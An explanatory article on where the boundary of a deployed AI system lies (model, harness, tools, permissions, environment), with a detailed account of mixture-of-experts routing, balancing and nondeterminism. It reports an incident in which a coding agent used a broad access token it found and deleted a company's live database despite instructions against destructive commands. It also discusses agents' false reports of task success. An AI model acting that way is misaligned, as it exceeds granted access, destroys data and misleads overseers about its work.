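# Where the boundary of a deployed AI system lies: mixtures of experts, tool-calling layers and agent wrappers

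## The parts of a deployed AI product

A deployed AI product, such as a chatbot or a coding assistant, consists of at least one trained model and a lot of ordinary software. The model turns text into more text. The software gives the model instructions, filters its input and output, connects it to files and websites, and shows the result to a user. Several companies may each supply a piece. People usually talk about the product as one thing, which causes confusion when they ask how capable it is, whether it is safe or who is responsible for its mistakes.

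### What a model does

A language model works on tokens, which are whole numbers that each stand for a word, part of a word or some other short string in a fixed vocabulary. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, software translates the text of a request into input tokens, the model produces output tokens, and software translates those back into text (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*).

An AI model has many layers of small processing units, or neurons, between its input and output. Each connection between neurons has a strength, called its weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that algorithms adjust these weights during training when the model makes mistakes, and that each layer comes to transform its input into something more abstract than the layer before. Some models divide certain layers into parallel sub-networks, or "experts", and use only a few of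 them for each token, but the experts are all parts of one model.

The last layer delivers a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In symbols, the model computes

*p*(next token | all tokens so far; *θ*)

where *θ* stands for the weights. Software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. A page of output takes hundreds of such steps.

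A model in this sense has no memory between calls and cannot act on its own. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) includes both limits in its definition. A chatbot seems to remember a conversation because software resends the earlier messages with each new one. Codex also works this way. According to Bolin, the prompt (the text that goes into the model) grows with every exchange, and the server need not store anything in between.

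### System, harness, agent, environment

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines an AI system as one or more models combined with other components, such as user interfaces or content filters, to make an application that people can use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system, which combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access.

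Many systems answer once and stop. In others, software called the harness runs the model in a loop. The model may output a tool call, which is structured text that names a function and its arguments, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The harness carries out the call or passes it to other software, adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again. It also manages what the model receives at each step, which matters because every model has a maximum input length. The model and its harness together make up an agent.

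The environment is whatever the agent can read from or change, including files, networks, accounts, people and other agents. It lies outside the product, but the results of the agent's work are found there. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent whose last message tells the customer that the flight is booked. The outcome of the task, however, is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

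### One request to a coding agent

A programmer types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The file holds part of a program's code, and the tests are small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses this request as an example in *How the agent loop works*, a guide for companies that want to build on its coding agent, Claude Code. The request goes through these steps:

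1. **Interface.** A terminal window takes the sentence and hands it to the harness. Claude Code also has a desktop app, extensions for code editors and a Slack connection, with the same loop behind all of them.
2. **Instructions.** The harness builds a prompt. It contains the builder's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools, any earlier conversation and the new request. The harness may add project rules from a file that the customer wrote. Codex also inserts a note on which folders the agent may write to.
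3. **Model and tool call.** A server runs the model on this prompt. The output is a tool call, which names the tool for terminal commands and supplies the command `npm test`.
4. **Execution.** The harness compares the call with its permission rules and, if they allow it, runs the command. Three tests fail.
5. **Result returned to the model.** The harness adds the test report to the conversation and runs the model again. The second output asks for the contents of `auth.ts` and of its test file. The third contains a change to `auth.ts` and another `npm test`. This time all three tests pass.
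6. **Final answer.** The fourth output is plain text: "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now." Because it contains no tool call, the loop ends and the text appears on the programmer's screen.

The model produced only four stretches of text. Other software opened the files, changed the code and ran the tests. Small settings in that software determine whether the job gets done. Anthropic notes that if the programmer had capped the loop at two rounds of tool use, it would have stopped before the edit. The model would have received a rejection message if the permission rules had refused the edit, and it would probably then have tried another approach or reported that it was stuck.

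The closing sentence is also model output, and it would look the same if it were false. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) treats such false reports of success as the main reason for putting checks into the harness. A harness could, for instance, rerun the tests itself and report success only if they pass.

The same request can also take different paths, partly because software draws tokens at random from the model's probabilities. Wiedmann and colleagues ran each configuration of a coding agent five times on scientific tasks with a time limit. In 42% of configurations, some of the five runs finished and others did not.

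### Who owns the parts

| Part | What it did in the example | Who may own or control it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Produced four outputs | The model developer, or anyone who downloads the weights if the developer publishes them |
| Model service | Translated text into tokens and ran the model | The model developer or a cloud company |
| Harness and interface | Built the prompts, ran the loop, displayed the answer | The application builder, sometimes the same firm as the model developer |
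| Instructions | Set the task and the rules of the project | The builder for the system prompt, the customer for project rules and the request |
| Tools | Ran the tests, read and edited files | The builder for built-in tools, the customer or outside suppliers for added ones |
| Permissions and limits | Let the commands run | The builder for the defaults, the customer for changes to them |
| Environment | Held the code, the tests and any passwords | The customer and its hosting companies |

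Anthropic makes both the model and the harness in Claude Code, which makes the boundary between them harder to see. The boundary is clearer when different companies supply the parts. Cursor, a code editor, has its own agent, which can run on Anthropic's models. Anthropic's development kit lets another firm put the Claude Code loop inside its own application, so Anthropic supplies the harness and the other firm supplies the product. Users of OpenAI's Codex can send its requests to any service that accepts the same format, so they can keep the harness and replace the model.

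In *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2024) sort the organisations along this chain into producers of AI technology, providers of products, deployers, users, and partners who offer services such as integration or auditing. They add one more role, the affected entity, which may own none of the parts in the table and still bear the consequences when those parts fail.

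### True of a part, false of the whole

In March and April 2026 users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product:

- On March 4 the company lowered the default reasoning effort, the setting for how long the model works before it answers, from high to medium. It reversed this on April 7.
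- On March 26 it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it at every turn for the rest of the session, so the agent carried on with less and less record of why it had made its earlier edits. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.
- On April 16 it added a line to the system prompt that told the model to keep its messages short. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop, and the company removed the line on April 20.

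InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) points out that none of these changes touched the weights. Customers who called the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface saw no effect. The diagnosis is Anthropic's own, and the company has a commercial interest in clearing its models, but the repairs it describes were all to the product. So for some weeks Claude Code was less capable, even though the model it ran on, Claude Opus 4.6, was as capable as before. A new model, Opus 4.7, then arrived in Claude Code on the same day as the new system prompt. Someone who compared Claude Code in February and in late April could therefore have been comparing two different models at two different effort settings.

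Safety also depends on the parts around the model. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) describes how one fault, the tendency to make things up, can cause different errors in different products. A bare model may give a false historical fact, a customer-service chatbot may describe a refund policy that the company does not have, and an agent with access to payments may issue the wrong refund. Evaluators would learn little about the refund errors by testing for false historical facts. Protections, too, can cover only some parts of a product. Codex confines its own terminal tool to a sandbox, a closed-off area with limited access to files and networks, but Bolin notes that tools from outside suppliers run without that protection and must enforce their own. The claim that Codex runs in a sandbox may therefore be false for a customer who has added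 such tools.

Responsibility is the hardest of the three to place, as an accident in April 2026 shows. An agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which provides software to car-rental businesses. The harness was Cursor, the model was Claude Opus 4.6, and a cloud company, Railway, hosted the database (Jacobs, *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*). According to PocketOS's chief executive, Jeremy Crane, the agent was doing a routine job in a test area when it ran into a mismatch of credentials, and its instructions prohibited destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them (Chandler, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*).

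Abdelwahab gives Railway's account of the rest in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to send Railway a deletion command. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account, although Railway also offered tokens with narrower access. Customers had 48 hours to undo such a deletion if they made it on Railway's website, but a command sent through the programming interface took effect immediately. Jacobs reported that the backups were lost too, but Abdelwahab writes that they only looked unavailable and that Railway recovered all the data.

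Each party here can blame another. The model produced the destructive command, but a command does nothing until something executes it. PocketOS had a rule against such commands, but the rule was only a sentence in a prompt. By Macedo's criterion, that is not a control, because a control has to work whether or not the model follows instructions. Railway received a valid token and did what it would have done for any script. Railway is not a neutral source, but Abdelwahab concedes that the token was too easy to create with too much access and that the missing delay was a flaw. Railway has since made the arrangement safer, without any change to the AI, by adding the 48-hour delay to its programming interface. If the same model in the same harness sent the same command now, the customer could undo it.

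### Words that shift between authors

"Harness" acquired its present meaning only recently. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents, traces the formula "agent = model + harness" to a series of engineering posts from early 2026. "Scaffold" is the older word, and authors disagree on whether the two differ. *SIA* (2026) uses both words for every fixed part of an agent except the weights. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats the model, harness and scaffold as separate, with the scaffold providing access to tools. Other authors use "scaffold" for what exists before the model runs, such as the system prompt and tool descriptions, and "harness" for what operates afterwards. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) rejects that split because harnesses keep rebuilding the prompt and the list of tools while they run.

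Writers also use "agent" inconsistently. Bolin writes of "our agent (or 'harness')", which excludes the model, whereas Wiedmann and colleagues use the word for the model and harness together. The evaluation harness that software testers use is a different thing, a program that sets tasks for an agent and grades the results.

Here "model" means the trained network alone. "Harness" means everything that runs the model in a loop, passes on its tool calls and manages its input, whatever term the original author used. Macedo's narrower definition also requires at least one control that does not depend on the model's cooperation. That requirement makes sense for Macedo's purpose, which is to distinguish well-engineered products, but it would be awkward for questions of safety because it would exclude the most careless wrappers. "Agent" means the model and harness together, so every agent is a system,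 but a chatbot that only answers questions is a system and not an agent.

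## How a mixture of experts routes tokens inside one model

A mixture of experts is a model that divides some of its layers into experts. In each of these layers, a small learned function called the token router selects the experts for each token. Developers usually train the router and the experts together. In a model without experts, called a dense model, every token passes through the same feed-forward weights.

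### One layer, step by step

Most language models are transformers, which stack dozens of similar blocks. Inside the network a token is a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. Each block first runs an attention step, which mixes in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network, which processes the token's vector by itself. A mixture-of-experts layer has a router and a set of feed-forward networks where a dense model has just one. It works like this:

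1. The token's vector, *x*, arrives from the attention step.
2. The router computes a score *s*ᵢ for every expert. In the usual design it stores one learned vector per expert, multiplies it with *x* number by number and adds up the products.
3. The router keeps the *k* highest scores. The other experts do not run.
4. A function called softmax turns the remaining scores into positive weights that add up to 1.
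5. Each selected expert processes *x*, and the layer adds up the outputs in proportion to the weights. The block then adds this sum to *x* and passes the result on.

In symbols, if *E*ᵢ(*x*) is the output of expert *i*, the layer computes

*y* = Σ *g*ᵢ *E*ᵢ(*x*), where *g*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*s*ⱼ)

and both sums run over the *k* selected experts only.

Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, and *k* is 2. The layer keeps experts 1 and 2. The exponentials of their scores are 7.39 and 2.72, which add up to 10.11, so their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. If the first number in expert 1's output is 1 and the first number in expert 2's output is 3, the first number in the layer's output is 0.73 × 1 + 0.27 × 3 = 1.54. The layer doesn't run experts 3 and 4, so they add nothing to the output.

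Some models apply softmax to all the scores before discarding the low ones, and both methods are common. The two weights would then be 0.61 and 0.22, which add up to 0.83. ElKady, Radwan and Raza (2026) describe the drawback in *Mixture-of-Experts*. When a router spreads its probability over many experts, the output shrinks merely because most of the probability went to experts that did not run.

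The router makes a new selection for each token at each mixture-of-experts layer. Two tokens in the same sentence can take different paths, and so can the same word in two contexts. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 92 of these layers, each with its own router and 896 experts, of which 16 run for each token. A prompt of 1,000 tokens therefore involves 92,000 selections. Expert 5 in one layer has no particular connection with expert 5 in the next.

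DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, uses 8 of 256 experts per layer, which allows about 4 × 10¹⁴ combinations, as Boix-Adsera and Rigollet calculate in *The power of fine-grained experts* (2025). A layer that uses 2 of 8 has only 28. Boix-Adsera and Rigollet prove that a layer with many combinations can represent some functions that a layer with far fewer cannot, even if both have the same number of active weights. They give the example of a model that must handle three topics in three languages. If it uses one expert at a time, it needs nine experts, one for each pairing of topic and language. If it uses two at a time, it needs only six, three for the topics and three for the languages. The proof concerns what a layer could represent, and doesn't show that training would learn those functions or that real experts divide up the work so neatly.

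### Total and active parameters

A mixture of experts has two sizes because most experts are idle for any given token. Its total parameters are all the weights it stores, and its active parameters are those used to process one token. Memory depends mainly on the total parameters, and computation per token depends mainly on the active ones.

Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral released in December 2023, has 47 billion total parameters and about 13 billion active ones, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026). Each layer uses two of its eight experts for each token. The model has only one copy of everything outside the experts, so its total is lower than the 56 billion parameters that eight complete models of 7 billion, as the name suggests, would have. If *S* is the number of parameters that every token uses and *X* is the number in all the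 experts, both in billions, then *S* + *X* = 47 and *S* + *X*/4 = 13. The experts therefore hold about 45 billion parameters and the rest of the network less than 2 billion.

Developers count active parameters in different ways. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model with 31.75 billion parameters. Each of its 23 mixture layers has 128 routed experts, six of which run for a given token, and one larger expert that always runs. The experts hold 94% of the weights, but only 1.84 billion expert weights are active at a time. Attention and other components bring the active total to 3.31 billion under NVIDIA's convention, which excludes the table that turns input tokens into vectors. Including the table brings it to 3.75 billion. A legal threshold based on parameters has to specify which count applies.

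It is unclear whether a model's active or total parameter count better predicts what it can do. Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026), in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, derives worst-case error bounds for an idealised class of models. In these bounds, active parameters play the role that all parameters play in a dense model, and the choice among experts adds a smaller term. Experiments suggest that the idle weights matter more. Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026), in *Slicing and Dicing*, trained more than 2,000 models with up to 6.6 billion parameters. When they held the active parameters fixed and added experts, prediction error kept falling, even when the layers stored 128 times as many expert weights as they used per token. Mixtures beat dense models at all but the two smallest sizes, and Li and colleagues attribute those exceptions to too little training data.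 So a model with 30 billion active parameters out of a trillion is probably more capable than a dense model with 30 billion, although the two need similar amounts of computation per token.

### From 1991 to Kimi K3

In 1991 Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton described a mixture of experts, a set of networks that each learned part of a problem, with a gating network that weighted their answers. *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) dates the breakthrough for large models to 2017, when Noam Shazeer and colleagues showed that a network could keep its accuracy while running only a small fraction of its experts. Their router added random noise to the scores before selecting experts, so that those with slightly lower scores were sometimes chosen during training. In 2020 Google's GShard, a translation model with 600 billion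 parameters, brought the method to very large transformers. Soon afterwards the Switch Transformer reduced *k*, the number of experts selected for each token, to 1.

Since Mixtral, developers have moved towards more and smaller experts. The inner width of each expert is 16,384 in the larger Mixtral 8x22B but only 2,048 in Kimi K2, according to *MoRE* (2026). Adding experts can increase a model's capacity with little extra computation per token. The South Korean model A.X K2 has 256 experts per layer, up from 192 in its predecessor, but the active parameters stayed at 33 billion, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026).

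| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share | Routed experts per token | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 2024 | 141 billion | 39 billion | 28% | 2 of 8 | *MoRE* |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% | 8 of 256 | Boix-Adsera and Rigollet |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion | 3.1% | 8 of 384 | *MoRE* |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | 16 of 896 | Kimi |
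| A.X K2 | 2026 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 4.8% | 8 of 256 | *A.X K2 Technical Report* |

Mistral's Large 4 takes the same approach. It has a trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, according to Franzen's *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (2026). Mistral published the weights in October 2026.

Smaller experts seem to suit larger models. Li and colleagues found that models with 50 million active parameters did best with experts a quarter to half the size of an ordinary feed-forward network. At 300 million, the best size was an eighth or less. Models that used a single expert per token did worse than the general trend predicted. Li and colleagues suspect this happens because each token then corrects only one row of the router's weights, so the router cannot learn to compare experts.

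Many models also have shared experts, which run for every token whatever the router chooses. They can hold patterns useful for almost every token, such as basic grammar, so the routed experts don't each have to learn them. Kimi K3 has two per layer and A.X K2 has one. The evidence that they help is weak. In Li and colleagues' experiments, replacing some of the routed capacity with a shared expert left performance the same or made it worse. But Kimi K3 is about 400 times as large as their largest model, and developers may have other reasons for using shared experts. The A.X K2 team mentions efficiency in use as well as shared knowledge.

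### Why routers need balancing

Without some correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. Experts that happen to do well early in training receive more tokens, learn from them and get even higher scores, while the others hardly learn. In the worst case, a model with 128 experts effectively uses only a handful, and the rest take up memory without contributing anything.

The traditional remedy is an extra term in the quantity that training minimises:

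*L* = *α* *N* Σ *f*ᵢ *P*ᵢ

Here *N* is the number of experts, *f*ᵢ is the fraction of tokens that expert *i* receives, *P*ᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it, and *α* sets the strength of the penalty. With four experts and one selection per token, if each expert receives a quarter of the tokens and has an average probability of a quarter, the sum is 4 × 1/16 and the penalty is *α*. If expert 1 receives every token with a probability of 1, the penalty is 4*α*. The formula needs both factors because *f*ᵢ is based on a count, which changes in jumps and provides no gradient for training, while *P*ᵢ changes smoothly.

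This penalty competes with the model's main task. If *α* is too small, the router still sends most tokens to a few experts. If it is too large, many tokens go to experts that suit them less well, and the experts become more alike.

DeepSeek-V3 uses a method that interferes less. Each expert has a bias, a number that the router adds to the expert's score when selecting experts but ignores when calculating the weights. After every training step, software lowers the bias of overloaded experts by a small fixed amount and raises the bias of underused ones. Suppose expert 2 in the earlier example is overloaded and its bias has fallen to −0.6. Its adjusted score is then 0.4, below expert 3's 0.5, so expert 3 takes its place. The router calculates the weights from the original scores, 2.0 and 0.5, which gives 0.82 and 0.18.

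DeepSeek still combined the biases with a weak balancing penalty, because the biases alone gave worse results. Li and colleagues found that most settings of the two methods worked about equally well, but a bias step of 0.001 could do harm in layers with 512 or more experts.

Kimi K3, which has 896 experts, calculates the biases directly using a method called quantile balancing. *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) sets out the mathematics. For each token in a batch, an expert's score has to reach a threshold for the expert to be selected. The expert's new bias can be found by sorting the gaps between its scores and these thresholds from smallest to largest. If the expert should receive 100 tokens, its new bias is the hundredth gap, which raises its score to the threshold for exactly 100 tokens. Changing every expert's bias also moves the thresholds,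 so a single round does not generally produce a perfect balance.

### What other people's requests can change

A company that serves a model to many users processes tokens from different requests together in batches. This saves time because a chip can load a set of weights once and apply it to every token in the batch. Mixtures of experts lose part of this saving because tokens in the same batch need different experts. According to *XShare* (2026), batches of 32 tokens used 62% of all experts and batches of 64 used 95%, even though each token used only a few.

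The weights of a large mixture do not fit on one chip. At four bits each, the 2.8 trillion parameters of Kimi K3 take up about 1.4 terabytes. Providers use expert parallelism, in which each chip permanently holds some of the experts. At every mixture layer, a token's vector travels to the chips that hold its selected experts, and the results travel back. The model may therefore occupy several machines, none of which could produce text on its own, so the hardware is a poor guide to where one model ends and another begins.

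Uneven demand is a problem here because the whole layer has to wait for its busiest chip. Some systems therefore limit how many tokens an expert accepts from each batch:

capacity = *c* × *k* × *T* / *N*

where *T* is the number of tokens in the batch and *c*, the capacity factor, leaves some slack. With 1,000 tokens, eight experts, *k* = 2 and *c* = 1.25, each expert accepts 312 tokens. If 400 tokens have the same expert among their top two, 88 of them must do without it. The layer either sends them to another expert or drops that part of the computation. Whether a user's token gets its preferred expert can then depend on what strangers typed at the same moment. *DiFR* (2025), which is about how to verify a provider's outputs, lists this dependence as a separate source of variation from rounding error.

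Many current systems avoid dropping any token's assignment to an expert. The survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) includes "dropless" software, which processes every assignment however uneven the load, in the standard design of 2026. Li and colleagues also found that dropless training gave slightly better models. But users of a commercial service usually can't find out which method it uses.

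Other methods deliberately make the selection depend on the batch. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (Oncescu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that replaces some of the experts a token would have selected with experts the chip has already loaded for other tokens. With batches of 16, this cut the time spent in the mixture layers by 39% in one Qwen3 model and by 15% in a larger one, with no statistically significant loss of accuracy. *BASE* (2026) describes a related method that limits the number of experts for the whole batch.

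Average accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change, so these results do not rule out an effect on a particular request. They also make it harder to separate the model from the service that runs it, because a cloud company that adopts such a method changes which weights the model uses without changing the weights themselves.

### Rounding errors, with and without experts

Dense models, which don't route tokens between experts, can also answer the same prompt differently in different batches. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can affect the last digit. In the common 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Kernels, the low-level programs that run a model, may split long sums differently for different batch sizes. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites 2025 work by Horace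 He and Thinking Machines Lab, who identified this dependence on batch size as the main reason a served model's output varies even when the software always takes the most probable token. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny error can change which one is chosen, and the model then continues from a different token.

The effect depends heavily on the number format. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured how much the probability of the top token varied in four dense models under different serving conditions. It varied roughly four to eleven times as much in BF16 as in FP16, although both are 16-bit formats. A difference of about this size is expected, because FP16 keeps three more binary digits, which makes its rounding steps eight times finer.

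Small numerical changes can change the wording of many answers without much effect on scores. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran three models with and without prefix caching, which reuses earlier computation when prompts begin in the same way. On school mathematics problems, the wording changed in 34% to 47% of answers. Average accuracy moved by less than one percentage point in each model, because 1% to 2% of answers went from right to wrong and a similar number went from wrong to right.

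A mixture is also vulnerable to tiny changes in a layer's input, which can make the output jump, whereas in a dense layer they normally change the output only slightly. Suppose expert 3 in the worked example had a score of 0.9999 instead of 0.5. A rounding error could then lift it above expert 2, and a quite different sub-network would supply 27% of the layer's output.

Such switches happen often when the same model runs on separate programs for training and serving. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) found different experts in about 10% of router decisions. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the selected experts differed in an average of 3.69 out of 24 layers per token, and only 8% of tokens had the same experts in every layer. The differences between the two programs' raw scores for candidate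 next tokens had a standard deviation of 0.240 where the routing agreed in every layer and 0.457 where it disagreed in seven or more. Rounding error was therefore considerable even without a switch. The result doesn't show that switching caused the larger differences, since tokens with more rounding error to begin with would also be more likely to switch experts.

The best-matched comparison with a dense model concerns training. In *MoE Pretraining*, Xin (2026) trained small models repeatedly and changed only how the work was split between processes, which alters the order of additions. In the first steps, the router decisions that changed were almost exclusively near-ties. By the end, two mixtures trained this way differed in their predictions 80% as much as two mixtures with different random starting weights. For dense models with the same number of active parameters, the figure was 12%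 in 32-bit arithmetic and 58% in 16-bit. Near-ties made up 2.7% of decisions in layers with 8 experts and 23% in layers with 64. Quality did not suffer in any of these cases. In training, though, every error feeds into the weights and grows. A served model has fixed weights, so the gap between mixtures and dense models could be much smaller.

Verma ran a single prompt through each model in five different batch contexts. In the first run, a dense model gave two different answers and a mixture gave four. That contrast did not hold up over five repeats of the experiment, in which one dense model gave one distinct answer and another gave two, while one mixture gave two and another averaged 3.8. The results are compatible with mixtures being more sensitive to batch context, but they do not show that routing is the cause, because the models also differed in size and design and Verma did not record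 which experts ran.

Providers can remove the batch-dependent rounding with kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. These kernels reduce throughput. *IsoMoE* (2026) cites a loss of up to 52% for Llama-3 models, which are dense. The kernels also would not help with capacity limits or batch-aware routing, where other requests affect which experts run even if the arithmetic is exact.

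## Whether experts or routed models count as separate parts

Inside a mixture-of-experts model, a token router chooses among experts. Some products also have a request router outside the model, which reads a user's message and sends it to one of several complete models. An expert may not be a part in the same sense as a complete model. A practical way to decide is to ask whether engineers could test the expert or model by itself, remove it and know what the product had lost, or replace it without changing anything else.

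An ordinary expert only turns one vector into another. It can't take a question as input or produce an answer, so nobody can test it by itself. Researchers have to study an expert inside the working model, by recording which tokens the router sends to it or by switching it off. Removing or replacing an expert would be useful if the work were divided among experts in some recognisable way, but researchers disagree about whether it is.

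### The dispute over specialisation

Studies differ on whether experts specialize in subjects such as law or chemistry, as their name suggests. Some find experts that run more often for text on certain subjects, while others find that routing depends mostly on the word itself or its grammatical role. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) grouped tokens by the experts they used in a standard mixture. The groups were categories such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles, and the words of a single document were scattered across many of them.

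*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues that routing reflects which token vectors lie close together inside the network. There is no reason to expect this closeness to match human ideas of similarity unless training explicitly rewards it. Specialisation is also hard to measure, because the usual mix of training text has no known list of subjects to compare the routing with. According to *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026), experts specialise in clear clusters when the training data is artificial and the clusters are known, but it is unclear whether this holds for ordinary training text.

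In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) made the most direct case against the idea that experts specialize by subject. They ran three models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects, which they grouped into nine fields such as mathematics, chemistry, and business and law. In each layer, they recorded the weight the router gave each expert at the last token of a question, then averaged the weights by field. They then looked for a "standing committee", a group of experts that ranked near the top in more than 80% of the fields, with little change in rank between fields.

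They found committees of two to five experts. These are the shares of routing weight that the committees took in the three layers that the paper presents for each model:

| Model | Routed experts per layer | Committee size | Share of routing weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 3 to 4 | 61% to 71% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 3 to 5 | 51% to 67% |
| OLMoE | 64 | 2 to 3 | 30% to 44% |

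According to the paper's summary, the committee receives a majority of the routing weight. That is not true of these OLMoE layers, though the committee's share there is still about ten times what an equal division would give. The fields also shared most of their top experts. In a model that uses eight experts per token, any two fields had between seven and eight of them in common on average.

The method probably exaggerates the overlap. In a multiple-choice exam, the last token of the prompt may well be the same in every subject, such as the colon after "Answer". A router that responds mainly to words would select similar experts whatever the question was about. Wang, Xu and colleagues also analysed general web text, which is a better test, but most of their evidence comes from the exam.

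They then switched off the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. Accuracy fell from 39% to 12% for an early layer, 9% for a middle layer and 3% for a late one. The model depends on these experts, but it's hard to say for what. Guessing would get about 25% right, so the damaged model was probably producing broken output and not just lacking knowledge. Wang, Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not compare the committee with random experts or with other experts that the router uses equally often.

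Words such as "which", "suppose" and "the" tended to go to committee members in several fields, while technical terms went to many other experts. Models with shared experts, which run for every token, show a similar concentration. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Ying, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examined 13 models and identified the neurons that contributed most to each answer. In the models with shared experts, the ten experts that contributed most often were all shared. The design partly explains this, because a routed expert can contribute only when the router selects it.

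### Specialised neurons in mixed experts

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, offer an explanation for the conflicting results. Each expert is a network with many neurons, and they measured the neurons instead of the experts, using six models and nine groups of text. Chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese each had one group of free-form text and one of multiple-choice questions, and code had one group. Each group had 128 documents, which they split into two halves.

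They scored every neuron by how much it added to the layer's output:

*I* = ‖*w*‖ √(Σ (*p a*)²)

Here *a* is the neuron's activation for a token, *p* is the weight the router gives to the neuron's expert (zero if the expert doesn't run), and ‖*w*‖ is the length of the vector through which the neuron affects the output. The sum runs over all tokens in the text. For a single token, a neuron with an activation of 2 and a vector of length 3, in an expert with a weight of 0.5, scores 3.

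In each layer, they selected the top 6.25% of neurons for each group of text. Two random selections of this size would share about 6% of their neurons. Selections for two halves of the same group shared 58% to 74%, depending on the model, and selections for different groups shared 15% to 24%. The gap appeared in all six models and at all four selection sizes they tried.

Texts within a group share particular top neurons as well as experts. Some overlap in neurons would occur by chance if, for example, mathematics texts always went to the same few experts, because their top neurons would all come from those experts. Zhou and colleagues calculated how much overlap this would produce if the neurons within each expert were random. The real overlap was 22 to 40 percentage points higher.

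These neurons are concentrated in a minority of experts. Zhou and colleagues looked at the neurons that were in the top set for only one group. For a typical group, 13% to 23% of the experts in a layer held an unusually large share of these neurons, and together contained 66% to 83% of them. The same experts also held neurons that mattered for other subjects.

Suppose an expert has 1,000 neurons, of which 60 matter for mathematics and another 60 for medicine. The router can usefully select it for both subjects, so a study that counts selections will classify it as a generalist. A second expert has 90 neurons for mathematics and 20 for medicine. The router will probably send it somewhat more mathematics, and a study that looks for routing preferences will detect that. Both studies are correct about what they measured. In five of the six models, the experts with many of one group's neurons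 received a share of that group's tokens 14 to 26 percentage points larger than their share of other text. In the sixth, Qwen1.5-MoE, the difference was only 4 points.

The neurons this study identifies for a subject depend partly on the format of the text. Free-form and multiple-choice texts from the same field shared only 35% of their top neurons on average, compared with 61% to 67% for two samples in the same format. Some of the apparent specialisation in medicine may therefore be specialisation in medical exam questions.

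An expert's work also changes during training. Zhou and colleagues ranked OLMoE's neurons by importance and found that the ranking near the start of pre-training had a correlation of just 0.34 with the ranking at the end. A developer who knew what expert 5 did in an early version would therefore know rather little about expert 5 in the finished model, although the rankings of whole experts looked much steadier from one saved version to the next.

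### What pruning removes

Pruning deletes weights from a trained model to save memory, so it directly tests whether experts can be removed. Large models can lose many experts, but the choice of experts can matter greatly, and how often the router uses an expert is sometimes a very bad guide to whether the model can do without it. *REAP the Experts* (2025) compares several rules for choosing which experts to remove. With half its experts removed, Kimi K2 had an average benchmark score of 0.056 under a rule based on frequency of use and 0.624 under the paper's own rule. The corresponding scores for Llama 4 Scout were 0.449 and 0.472, compared with 0.522 for the full model.

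These results show that models have spare capacity. If experts were separate parts in the ordinary sense, we should also be able to keep only the ones needed for a subject. Wang, Bhagia and Min tried this with a standard mixture of 128 experts per layer. For each subject, they kept only the experts with the highest average routing probability on sample questions. Accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points with a quarter of the experts left, and by about 15 with an eighth left. The full model scored only 42% on MMLU, where guessing gives about 25%, so even the smaller loss was more than half of its advantage over guessing. A more sophisticated selection method did not solve the problem.

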